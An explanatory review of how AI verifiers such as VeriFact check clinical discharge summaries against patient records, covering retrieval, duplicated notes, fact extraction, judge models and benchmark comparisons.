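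In one of Chung and colleagues' examples, the judge was given only seven facts and returned a verdict that looks like false support. The claim was "Taking Ambien instead of methadone led to the patient's altered mental state." (Ambien is a sleeping pill and methadone is an opioid.) A nurse had recorded that the man took one instead of the other. But one physician had written that his altered mental state was from infection, and another that infection was the likely cause. Another fact was that his pain medication "may have complicated" his mental state. The judge answered Supported and cited the nurse's note, which records the mix-up but no effect of it.

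### Similarity is not evidence

VeriFact uses the proposition itself as the query in all three methods, so the search favours facts that resemble the proposition. It can therefore favour a fact that doesn't settle whether the proposition is true, such as the nurse's note, over a less similar fact that does.

Suppose a summary states that a patient has no drug allergies, but the record shows that she came out in hives after a dose of penicillin. An embedding might connect hives with allergy, but the record may also contain dozens of lines such as "No known drug allergies" from earlier notes. Those lines are closer to the claim in wording and meaning, so they would fill the top of the search results and support a dangerous mistake.

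Usmanova and colleagues describe a similar failure in general fact-checking. One claim was that a vaccine candidate had reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search returned a passage about a different group in the trial, where the figure was 70%, so the system marked a true claim as refuted. The passage was about the right vaccine and the right outcome, which made it a good match by any measure of similarity.

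To measure how much such failures matter, Usmanova and colleagues changed only the evidence, keeping the same prompt and the same judge, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. They used 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from fact-checking websites, and 55 from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts. In the one-shot condition, the judge received three passages found by a TF-IDF search. The gold evidence was what human annotators had linked to each claim.

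| Evidence | AVeriTeC, correct verdicts | ClimateCheck, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One-shot retrieval | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Iterative retrieval | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The model was more than twice as accurate on AVeriTeC with gold evidence as with retrieved passages. It also did much better with no evidence than with the retrieved passages. It may already have known many of the claims, since AVeriTeC takes them from public websites, and the passages may have led it to answer that the evidence was insufficient. A model can't already know a patient's private history, so we can learn little about hospitals from the result with no evidence. The gap between retrieved and gold evidence is more relevant, though it would probably be smaller for VeriFact, which uses a better search and supplies up to 50 facts.

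Usmanova and colleagues also tested two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, on four collections of claims. Both models were 14 to 22 points more accurate with gold evidence than with retrieved evidence. Compared with no evidence, passages from a BM25 search raised both models' accuracy on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 19 to 24 points on ClimateCheck. The posts in ClimateCheck use slang and hashtags and share few words with scientific abstracts. For a post joking that the ice caps were disappearing fast, the search returned an unrelated paper about sea-surface temperature.

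The iterative condition follows a 2025 system called FIRE, in which the judge can trigger another search. After reading the first three passages, the model either gave a verdict or triggered a second search, received eight passages and tried again. It did a second search on 16 of the AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the ClimateCheck claims. This produced six more correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

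A second search can help only if the model detects that it needs one, and evidence that looks relevant gives it little reason to keep looking. On AVeriTeC, 33 final verdicts were wrong. The model ran a second search for 16 claims, so at least 17 of the errors came from claims it judged from the first three passages alone.

### Searching without the claim

Another option is to leave the claim out of the query. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and then checked samples of them. Their program searches using only the name of the article's subject. For an article about the engineer Vannevar Bush, it fetches the whole Wikipedia page on Bush and compares each extracted claim with it. In a separate check, it uses up to three pages from 133 approved websites, none of them Wikipedia.

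The program therefore checks every claim in an article against the same evidence, and a false claim can't lead it to passages that happen to resemble the claim. But the program never looks for details that appear elsewhere. A true claim about one of Bush's wartime projects might be supported only by the page about that project. In a sample of articles by GPT-5 mini whose subjects had a Wikipedia page, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the undecided claims mainly to gaps in Wikipedia's coverage, but some of them may have support on pages that the program didn't open.

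This design doesn't carry over directly to a patient's record, where almost every claim is about the patient and a search for the subject would return everything. A verifier could turn the claim into a neutral question. "Why was the patient intubated?" keeps the topic but drops the septic shock, so the search would no longer favor facts about septic shock over facts about other causes. The question would also lose details that sometimes help, such as a dose or a date, so it might work best alongside the original query. A neutral question wouldn't help when the topic itself is the mistake. To check whether the man with cholangitis had cardiomyopathy, the verifier has to search for cardiomyopathy, and in a record full of other heart problems that search will always return something similar.

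## How is the reference context put together?

The search returns a list of scored facts. Before the judge reads them, the verifier removes duplicates, keeps the top N, puts them in order and labels each one with its origin. These steps can change the verdict even when the search returns the same facts.

VeriFact removes only exact duplicate facts. It labels each remaining fact with the category and description of its note, such as "Physician" and "Attending Progress Note", which show what kind of clinician wrote the note. The label doesn't include the heading the text appeared under or whether the clinician typed or pasted the text.

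### One claim in three formats

Chung and colleagues didn't know in advance how best to arrange the facts. A list in order of relevance can put outdated information above newer information, so they also tried two chronological formats. Here is a shortened context for the claim "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock" in all three. The nursing facts come from the man's record, but the physician's fact, the scores and the calendar dates are fictional. (MICU stands for medical intensive care unit.)

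The relevance score format puts the highest score first:

```
1. Score 0.84 | Physician, attending note | The patient has septic shock.
2. Score 0.81 | Nursing, progress note | The patient was intubated for the procedure.
3. Score 0.80 | Nursing, progress note | The patient was intubated for the procedures.
4. Score 0.69 | Nursing, progress note | The patient was extubated shortly after return to MICU.
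```

The absolute time format drops the scores, adds the dates of the stay and starts with the earliest note:

```
Admission: 2150-03-05 15:00 to 2150-03-10 15:00
1. 2150-03-06 05:10 | Nursing, progress note | The patient was intubated for the procedure.
2. 2150-03-06 05:10 | Nursing, progress note | The patient was intubated for the procedures.
3. 2150-03-06 05:10 | Nursing, progress note | The patient was extubated shortly after return to MICU.
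4. 2150-03-07 07:30 | Physician, attending note | The patient has septic shock.
```

The relative time format keeps that order but counts back from discharge:

```
Admission: 5 days 0 hours ago to now
1. 4 days 15 hours ago | Nursing, progress note | The patient was intubated for the procedure.
2. 4 days 15 hours ago | Nursing, progress note | The patient was intubated for the procedures.
3. 4 days 15 hours ago | Nursing, progress note | The patient was extubated shortly after return to MICU.
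4. 3 days 15 hours ago | Physician, attending note | The patient has septic shock.
```

Chung and colleagues added the relative format because MIMIC-III hides patients' identities by moving every date to between 2100 and 2200, and they worried that such dates might confuse the model.

The relative times above don't exactly match the absolute ones because they copy a quirk of the original. In an example that Chung and colleagues print in all three formats, notes from 5:13, 9:11 and 15:27 on the same day are all labeled "1 days 12 hours ago", which is the time from midnight at the start of that day until discharge. A note from the evening of admission appears older than the admission itself. The relative format seems to have used each note's date without its time of day.

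### Did the format matter?

No format was best everywhere, so Chung and colleagues concluded that the judge was insensitive to the order of the facts and to the time labels. Absolute time gave the best result for atomic claims, and relevance order gave the best result for sentences.

But a format can help with one kind of text and hurt with another, and their results fit that pattern better. These are the agreement rates for atomic claims from model-written summaries, with 50 facts from the whole record:

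| Search method | Relevance score | Absolute time | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.2% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Hybrid | 83.1% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| Reranked | 86.0% | 88.8% | 86.9% |

Switching from relevance order to absolute time adds 4.4, 5.5 and 2.8 points, each more than the 1.2 points that reranking added to dense search. The 95% confidence intervals for relevance order and absolute time don't overlap in any of the three rows. For these claims, absolute time did better than relevance order in 23 of 24 comparisons across all search methods, numbers of facts and scopes.

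For sentences from model-written summaries, the change at 50 facts was under one point in either direction. For sentences from doctor-written summaries, absolute time did worse than relevance order in all 24 comparisons, by about 2 points at 50 facts (for example, 64.4% versus 66.8% with reranking). The comparisons within each group aren't independent because they share the same propositions, but random variation would be unlikely to produce such consistent results in opposite directions.

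The claim about Ambien and methadone is the example printed in all three formats. Given seven facts in either time format, the judge relied on the nurse's note and returned Supported. When the same facts were in relevance order, it returned Not Supported because the notes pointed to infection.

Chung and colleagues don't explain these differences, so any explanation is a guess. One guess is that the time formats may have made the judge more likely to answer Supported, as in the Ambien example. Like retrieving more facts, this would raise agreement on model-written summaries and could lower it where many statements lack support. This explanation also fits the results for atomic claims from doctor-written summaries, where agreement rose by less than a point with dense and reranked search. If this is the main reason, the gain in the table doesn't mean that the judge got better at finding errors.

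Dates may also help by restoring the order of events, which is rarely kept when text is split into atomic facts. A claim such as "The patient's blood pressure stabilized post-procedure" depends on that order. Sentences more often keep words such as "after" and "then", so dates would help them less. If so, the missing time of day could explain why relative time did worse than absolute time. Older admissions are probably not the main reason dates help, because the gain was about as large when the search covered only the current stay.

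A fact's position in the list might also matter. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found that the first few documents in a group had the most influence on a model's answer. But in the Ambien verdicts, the judge went against the nurse's note when it was first in the list and relied on it when it was last.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the formats differ in several ways. Relevance order comes with printed scores, while the time formats have dates instead. A cleaner test would keep the labels fixed and shuffle the facts.

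### How copying fills the context

The second and third nursing facts in a typical context can be almost the same. The two above, taken from the real reference context, differ by one letter ("for the procedure" and "for the procedures"), so exact matching kept both.

Near-duplicates are common because of copy-forward, which means pasting earlier notes into new ones. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured duplication in 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a ten-word sequence that had appeared earlier in the patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates. Just over half of the duplicated text came from the same author and the rest from someone else.

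The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 notes to 54.2% in 2020 notes. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the collection starts in 2015 and the earliest notes had little earlier text to match. The method also misses paraphrases, so the true share of repeated information is probably higher.

Copying is also common in intensive-care notes, which make up much of MIMIC-III. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, found that the copied share of trainee doctors' notes in one intensive-care unit rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes with orders, test results and other primary data, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. MIMIC-III's records are older, from 2001 to 2012, but copying was already common then. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*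 cites an early study that found 54% redundancy in progress notes and 78% in the notes doctors write when handing over patients.

Extraction can turn an exact copy into a near-duplicate. VeriFact splits a note into chunks by comparing its passages with one another, so the same pasted paragraph can be chunked differently in two notes. The language model may then word the facts slightly differently. If ten facts each appear in five wordings, they fill all fifty places in the reference context, and another fact that would settle the claim may be left out.

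One remedy is to remove copied text before extracting any facts. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) presents a program called TRACE for this. Many hospital systems record which earlier notes and templates an author drew on. TRACE compares the new note with each of those sources, finds the longest stretch of shared text, and repeats the search in the text on either side, which lets it recognise lightly edited copies. It keeps the first instance of copied text and deletes all template text.

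In a sample of 1,000 Stanford patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text, and language models extracted clinical details from the shortened notes about as well as from the originals. Cahoon and colleagues did not test claim checking, where deletions could do more harm. MIMIC-III has no data on where text came from, so for those notes TRACE treats as template text any sentence or paragraph of at least 50 characters that appears in more than five patients' notes. That could include a standard sentence reporting that a patient's lungs sound clear, and deleting it would leave a correct statement in the summary without support.

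Keeping only the first copy of a fact also loses the dates of the other notes that repeat it. A verifier could instead store one copy with the dates of all the notes it appears in. Merging facts with similar embeddings would catch more duplicates, but it could also merge "The patient was intubated" with "The patient was not intubated", or two different doses of the same drug.

### Why repetition is not corroboration

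Copies take up space and can make a statement look better established than it is. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each clinician who writes about it is right 90% of the time. One note in favour makes the claim 90% likely. If a second clinician checks independently and agrees, the probability rises to 0.9²/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 99%. If the second clinician only pasted the first note, the probability stays at 90%.

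A judge that counts notes would treat several paraphrases of one note the same as several different notes. Naphade tested how repetition affects language models, using controversial yes-or-no questions and documents that opposed each model's initial answer. Llama 3.1 70B, the model that VeriFact uses as its judge, changed its answer in 69.8% of cases after reading paraphrases of one document, compared with 62.9% after reading different documents. However, when the model did change its answer, it took an average of 1.67 paraphrases, compared with 1.27 different documents.

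Exact copies may do less harm. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment in which repeating a retrieved item word for word did not change the overall correctness of the answers.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested a subtler kind of repetition, in which two publications report on the same clinical trial. One claim they used was that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The model started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then had two further papers to offer it, a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial called ARISE.

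The researchers ran two tasks in separate sessions. In the first, the model saw both further papers and had to pick the one from an independent study. In the second, it saw the original report with just one of them, judged the claim, and marked whether the added paper was independent corroboration. They ran each input five times and, in the first task, also swapped the order of the two papers.

For each of three such claims, GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all ten runs. But in the second task, it marked the paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five runs for each claim. So it could recognise the shared origin when asked about it, but didn't account for it when weighing the evidence. In all 45 runs of the simpler controls, it correctly treated exact repeats as duplicates and inputs with nothing new as unchanged.

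For two further claims, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and instructed the model to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5 went from making the error in four runs in five to never making it, and it still counted the independent trial every time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error in all five runs even with the instruction. These results cover only a few hand-picked claims, and the repeated runs measure how consistent a model is, not how common the error is.

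Unlike a pasted paragraph, a later paper on a trial usually contains something new. Still, VeriFact is in a similar position to the model in the second task. It removes exact repeats, which models seem to handle well anyway, but keeps reworded ones without showing where they came from. A better label might group facts by their original note, so that five copies of a nurse's observation appear as one observation with five dates.

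*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that an instruction to ignore copies can also weaken the effect of evidence that isn't a copy. In a patient's record, the distinction isn't always clear, because a doctor may paste yesterday's finding after examining the patient and confirming it.

For many claims, none of this changes the verdict, because one clear fact is enough to support a statement about a patient's age or a procedure. Repetition matters more when the facts are ambiguous or conflict.

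### What a fact loses outside its note

The meaning of a statement in a note often depends on the words around it. Chung and colleagues reproduce a real note that lists phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, among a man's medicines, with a comment in brackets that he has not taken it for at least three weeks. A fact extracted without that comment would be "The patient takes phenytoin", and the judge would have to treat it as true.

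Negation is easy to lose in lists. A doctor might write "Denies fever, chest pain or vomiting", where the first word applies to all three symptoms. If the extractor applies it only to the fever, the record gains two symptoms that the patient never reported.

Under the heading "Family history", the line "breast cancer, age 50" refers to a relative. VeriFact's extractor works on chunks of about 100 words, so a long list can be separated from its heading, and the extractor could then produce "The patient had breast cancer at age 50". VeriFact's labels identify the type of note but not the section, so nothing in the reference context would reveal the mistake.

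The extractor can drop "rule out" just as it can drop "possible". A doctor who orders a scan to "rule out pulmonary embolism" only suspects a blood clot in the lungs. If the extractor records the clot as a fact, a summary with the same mistake will pass the check.

### Storing passages or quotes

The simplest way to avoid these losses is to store passages of the original text instead of extracted facts. A passage usually keeps the negation with the list it applies to and the doubt with its diagnosis, especially if the verifier adds the section heading. But passages are longer. Fifty passages of 100 words come to about 5,000 words, compared with 500 for fifty atomic facts of ten words. A passage also covers several subjects, so its embedding represents each of them less precisely, and the search may miss it more often.

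A verifier could combine the two by searching the atomic facts and showing the judge the passage each one came from. Several facts from the same paragraph would lead to one passage, which would also remove some of the near-duplicates. Chung and colleagues never mixed units this way, so we can't tell from their experiments how well it would work.

Another option is to require verbatim quotes, which a program can check by matching them against the source text, without a language model's judgment. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for medical questions. They gave 14 language models 222 questions and relevant sections of four clinical guidelines, and instructed them to follow every claim with an exact supporting quote. A program checked the quotes against the guidelines. Another language model, which saw only the question, the claim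 and its quotes, then decided whether the quotes supported the whole claim.

Most models quoted accurately, but their quotes often left out part of the evidence. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be advised about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote included the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start.

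The missing evidence was usually in sections that Claude Opus 5 had already read. When the researchers had a language model search those sections, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A judge that saw only the original quotes would have rejected many claims that the guidelines support.

Exact quotes prevent invented or altered evidence, but they can still mislead if they are too short. "Breast cancer, age 50" is an accurate quote from the family history, but without that heading it could be mistaken for the patient's own diagnosis. A verifier that stores quotes would therefore need to keep the heading and neighbouring sentences too, which would make its quotes much like passages.

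## How does the judge decide whether a statement is supported?

Once the reference context is ready, the judge decides whether its facts support the proposition. Researchers usually treat this as an entailment question.

### Supported or only likely

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise (the evidence) entails a hypothesis (the statement), contradicts it, or is neutral toward it, meaning that it doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. In logic, anyone who accepts a text must accept whatever it entails. Researchers who study language use a looser definition, in which a text entails a statement if a careful reader would conclude it from the text.

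These relations resemble VeriFact's three verdicts but don't match them exactly. For example, "The patient was intubated" is neutral toward "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock" because it doesn't include the reason for the intubation. VeriFact treats this as partial support and gives it the same verdict as a contradiction, Not Supported.

A statement can also be very likely without being entailed. Most people with acute cholangitis have a fever, so the man in the running example probably had one. But if the reference context contains nothing about his temperature, it doesn't support "The patient had a fever." A judge that accepted likely statements would miss many hallucinations, because language models tend to invent plausible details. But if a note records a very rare reaction to a drug, the record does support the statement that the patient had that reaction.

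### VeriFact's instructions to the judge

VeriFact's judge is Llama 3.1 70B with no extra training for the task. Chung and colleagues instruct it to decide first whether the reference context addresses the proposition at all. If it doesn't, the verdict is Not Addressed. If it does, the verdict is Supported when the support is complete and Not Supported otherwise. The judge also has to give a short reason.

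In the prompt's examples, the verdict comes before the reason. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so the reason can't change the verdict, but the reason can still show a clinician which facts to look at. Some verifiers give the reasoning first. *ThinknCheck* (2026), for example, trains a small model to write brief reasoning and then answer yes or no.

The claim that the man had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease is easy to judge because a physician's note states it outright. The claim about his breathing tube passes the first step because several facts mention the tube, but it fails the second because those facts give a different reason for the tube.

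Other propositions need clinical inference. In one of the prompt's examples, the proposition is "Mr. Sanchez has severe cardiac disease" and the reference gives only his LVEF, 23%. LVEF is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, and it is normally more than half. The sample verdict is Supported, and to reach it the judge has to know that an LVEF this low indicates severe cardiac disease.

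Another example contains a medical error. The proposition is that Jenny has poorly controlled diabetes, and the reference lists her hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, as 6.8%. The sample verdict is Not Supported, and the stated reason is that 6.8% is in the normal range. Doctors usually diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above. The verdict is still reasonable, since 6.8% is good control for most people with diabetes, but a judge that followed this reasoning could reject a correct statement that a patient has diabetes.

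### Other kinds of judge

A large language model can judge almost any kind of statement, but running one for every proposition is slow and expensive. The alternative is a small model trained only to check support, and the best known is MiniCheck, which Tang and colleagues released in 2024 and trained on artificial pairs of documents and claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested MiniCheck on about 3,000 of the biography claims that Min and colleagues collected. Its macro F1 was 0.827, close to GPT-4o's 0.840 and well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.731.

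*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compared MiniCheck and GPT-4o on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines claims about news articles, meetings, Wikipedia passages and chatbot answers. MiniCheck scored higher on six of the eleven test sets, the same on two and lower on three.

Small checkers can do much worse on unfamiliar material. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on artificial financial claims, which raised its F1 on a separate financial collection from 59.7% to 70.5%. A hospital's checker might need similar training on clinical notes. Other successors give more than a yes-or-no answer. For example, *InFi-Check* (2026) trains a checker to also name the type of error.

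A judge can also apply fixed rules. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) turns each statement into four fields: an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. A prescription might become "metoprolol" (a heart drug), "dosage", "50 mg daily" and "on discharge". For each statement in a summary, the program finds the most similar statement in the patient's record, then checks whether the numbers, times and logic agree.

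On 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries, this program had 89% precision and 82% recall. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect its rules. However, clinicians had reviewed the extracted propositions, so a fully automatic version would probably do worse. The four fields have no obvious place for a cause such as "due to worsening septic shock". The program also compares each statement with only one fact, so it can't combine two facts that together support a statement.

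### Four judges, the same five sentences

These results come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. In November 2026, Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues published a more controlled comparison. They gave four judges the same five retrieved sentences for each of 2,035 scientific claims. Three were prompted language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the fourth was a small NLI model based on DeBERTa, an earlier language model. None had extra training on these claims.

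The last three columns show the share of claims with each correct label that the judge labelled correctly:

| Judge | Macro F1 | Support | Contradict | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 63% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.720 | 74% | 39% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.639 | 82% | 27% | 80% |
| DeBERTa NLI model | 0.316 | 68% | 89% | 5% |

The language models made different kinds of mistakes. Of the 152 contradicted claims, Mistral labelled 57 as supported, Llama 32 and Qwen3 2. Qwen3 was the most cautious and answered "not enough evidence" for about a third of the supported claims. In a hospital, labelling a contradicted claim as supported leaves an error in the summary, while answering "not enough evidence" for a supported claim makes a clinician check it unnecessarily.

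The NLI model's low score comes partly from how the researchers used it. The language models read all five sentences together, but the NLI model scored each one separately. The researchers then combined its scores with this formula:

P = E / (E + C)

E is the sum of the five entailment probabilities, each multiplied by its sentence's relevance score, and C is the same sum for the contradiction probabilities. The verdict is "support" if P is at least 0.52, "contradict" if P is at most 0.48, and "not enough evidence" otherwise.

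The formula ignores the neutral probability so that four irrelevant sentences can't outweigh one relevant one. But it can therefore give a firm verdict even when there is almost no evidence. For one claim, the weighted probabilities were 97% neutral, about 1.65% entailment and about 1.35% contradiction. P was therefore 0.55, and the verdict was "support".

The claims came from two collections, SciFact and CliniFact. On the SciFact claims, which were all either supported or contradicted, the NLI model was right 74% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for the language models. On CliniFact, where most claims lacked enough evidence, the NLI model was right only 27% of the time.

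The researchers also tried accepting "support" or "contradict" only when the NLI model and a language model agreed, and answering "not enough evidence" otherwise. This lowered Qwen3's macro F1 to 0.739. It corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts but replaced 133 correct ones.

Small models can outperform prompted language models when they are trained on similar claims. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, used a collection of 17,803 biomedical and health claims. When given the reference evidence for each claim, small biomedical classifiers trained on the collection averaged a macro F1 of 0.692, compared with 0.648 for prompted language models.

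### Where the reasoning fails

A score measures how often a judge is wrong but not why. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors by the reasoning step in which they occur. The study shares several authors with MedScore and examines chatbot answers about mental health and pregnancy. Six language models judged claims from these answers, each against ten passages from medical literature. Claude Opus 4.7 then labelled the errors in 281 written explanations from each judge. Its labels mostly agreed with those of human annotators on a sample of 60.

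The table shows the share of explanations with each error. One explanation can contain several.

| Error | GPT-5.4 | Other five judges |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a conclusion that the evidence doesn't justify | 6.4% | 12.8–22.1% |
| Ignores relevant passages | 3.2% | 8.5–20.6% |
| Misunderstands a passage | 1.4% | 5.0–16.0% |
| Sounds more certain than the evidence allows | 2.8% | 9.6–15.3% |
| Fails to reconcile conflicting passages | 2.5% | 5.3–10.3% |
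| Relies on off-topic or weak passages | 0.4% | 1.1–6.0% |
| Adds information that isn't in the evidence | 0% | 0–2.8% |
| No error at any step | 89% | 64–79% |

The other five judges have between 24 and 119 billion parameters, so VeriFact's Llama 3.1 70B is probably closer to them than to GPT-5.4. The rates might differ for patient notes, which contain scattered facts about one person rather than general medical findings.

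Sound reasoning did not lead to good error detection. GPT-5.4 marked as refuted only 25.6% of the 86 sentences in which clinicians had confirmed factual errors. Mistral Small 3 caught 34.9%, although its reasoning was the worst of the six models. Huang and colleagues attribute this result mostly to lucky guesses. When GPT-5.4 was allowed to reason at greater length, it used eight times as many tokens but caught no more errors.

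Poor evidence was a large part of the problem. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search method met all five of the study's quality criteria, such as being about the right group of patients. If the passages don't reveal a mistake, a judge can reason correctly from them and still miss it.

#### Accepting partial support

Judges sometimes accept a statement when the evidence supports only part of it. For example, the judge accepted the Ambien claim, which should have been Not Supported under VeriFact's instructions.

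Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, trained a judge with 1 billion parameters and examined its errors. On LLM-AggreFact, its most common error was accepting a claim because it used the same words as the document, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. In another 4.6%, the judge failed to combine information from several sentences. On scientific claims, it more often made the opposite error, rejecting a claim unless the document stated every part of it.

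#### Using outside knowledge

In another of VeriFact's examples, the patient is allergic to latex and cefazolin, an antibiotic. The proposition is that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and the sample verdict is Not Addressed. The verdict is explained by the fact that the reference doesn't mention penicillin, which would have been enough. But the explanation also includes a claim that isn't in the reference, that people allergic to cefazolin are very unlikely to react to penicillin.

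The judge needs some outside knowledge to understand the evidence, so a complete ban on it wouldn't work. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of a claim that water boils at 100°C and a document that puts the boiling point at 212°F. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rejected the claim, although the two temperatures are the same. It might be better to let the judge use general knowledge to interpret a fact, but not to add facts about the patient. The judge could then use its knowledge of what an LVEF of 23% means, but couldn't assume that a man with cholangitis had a fever.

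Huang and colleagues told their judges to use only the passages, and few of their explanations contained outside information. VeriFact's prompt doesn't include this instruction, so its judge may add outside information more often.

#### Missing numbers and qualifiers

Changing a dose, a date or a word such as "possible" can alter the verdict even if the rest of the sentence stays the same. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues therefore instructed their language models to look closely at numbers, units, comparisons and qualifiers, but did not test how much this helped.

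The judge sometimes has to do a calculation to check a claim. Huang and colleagues describe a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours and a passage that gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. To compare them, the judge has to assume a weight. For a person who weighs 60 kg, the passage allows 300–600 mg, so the single dose is within the range. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested their small judge on claims based on school mathematics problems, 43.2% of its errors were in arithmetic. Fixed rules or a calculator could do much of this arithmetic more reliably.

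#### Being distracted by irrelevant passages

Deka and Singh measured distraction by testing the biomedical classifiers with three kinds of input. Their macro F1 averaged 0.547 with the claim alone, 0.386 with abstracts retrieved from the medical research database PubMed, and 0.692 with the reference evidence. The retrieved abstracts made correct predictions wrong about twice as often as they made wrong ones correct.

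To measure how useful a retrieved text is, the researchers compare three probabilities that a classifier gives to the correct label: c with the claim alone, r with the retrieved text and g with the reference evidence. For claims where the reference evidence helps, the score is roughly:

(r − c) / (g − c)

If c is 0.5, r is 0.6 and g is 0.9, the retrieved text provides a quarter of the possible benefit. The score is negative if the retrieved text makes the correct label less likely. The average score was 0.68 for questions based on PubMed abstracts but −0.38 for public-health claims, many of which depend on news or official guidance.

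A patient's own notes are usually the right source for a discharge summary, so hospitals may have less of this problem. The prompted language models also did better with retrieved abstracts than the classifiers did. The abstracts raised the language models' average macro F1 slightly, from 0.331 to 0.343. But many of the fifty facts about one patient will be on the right topic without settling the claim.

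#### Inventing quotations

A judge may also support its verdict with a quotation that appears nowhere in the evidence. Huang and colleagues don't count these quotations separately, but such quotations would fall under added information, which appeared in at most 2.8% of explanations. VeriFact's judge doesn't have to quote anything, so a program can't check its reasons by matching quotes against the source.

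### What the benchmarks test

To find out what kinds of reasoning LLM-AggreFact requires, Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on about 30,400 examples. They kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the benchmark's label and sorted them by type of reasoning.

Direct matching, where the judge finds a passage that states or contradicts the claim, was by far the most common type. The shares of other types varied greatly between datasets. Recognising that the document lacks the necessary information made up less than 1% of cases in AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) but more than 70% in FactCheck-GPT (chatbot answers). Synthesis, or combining several pieces of information, made up about half of AggreFact-CNN but was much less common overall. Checking a sequence of steps made up at most about 0.9% of any dataset.

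The researchers discarded the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the benchmark's label. Some of those labels may be wrong, but many of the examples are probably hard, so the full benchmark may require more complicated reasoning than these figures suggest.

A high score on the benchmark therefore mainly shows that a judge can find and match a relevant passage. It is weaker evidence that the judge can check claims that need several notes or a calculation. Average scores can also hide large differences. In November 2026, *GauntletScore* (2026), an auditable fact-checking system, and nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model, both averaged 79.5% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing would score 50%.

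| Test set | GauntletScore | nimble-v4-max |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 76.5% | 67.6% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 81.9% | 87.1% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Average of all eleven sets | 79.5% | 79.5% |

GauntletScore was almost 9 points better on the news summaries, where about half the cases need synthesis. That might make it the better choice for discharge summaries, but none of the eleven sets contains patient records, so a hospital would have to test both on its own notes.

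### Estimating the judge's confidence

If a verifier could flag the verdicts that are likely to be wrong, a clinician could review only those. One possible signal is the probability that the language model gives to the word it chose as its verdict. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that this probability was above 0.999 for more than 99% of verdicts, whether right or wrong. Many commercial models don't provide it.

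VERDI estimates confidence from the judge's written reasoning instead. The judge lists the claims in a text, checks each one and then gives an overall verdict. A separate program calculates three scores without calling the judge again:

- Step-verdict alignment is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its final verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims that fall on the majority side. It is 1 if the judge accepts or rejects all of them.
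- Evidence grounding is the share of quoted text that appears in the source, with longer quotations counting more.

The program also counts the words, negations, quotations and hedging words such as "however". A simple statistical model, fitted to verdicts that people have marked as right or wrong, turns these seven numbers into a confidence score.

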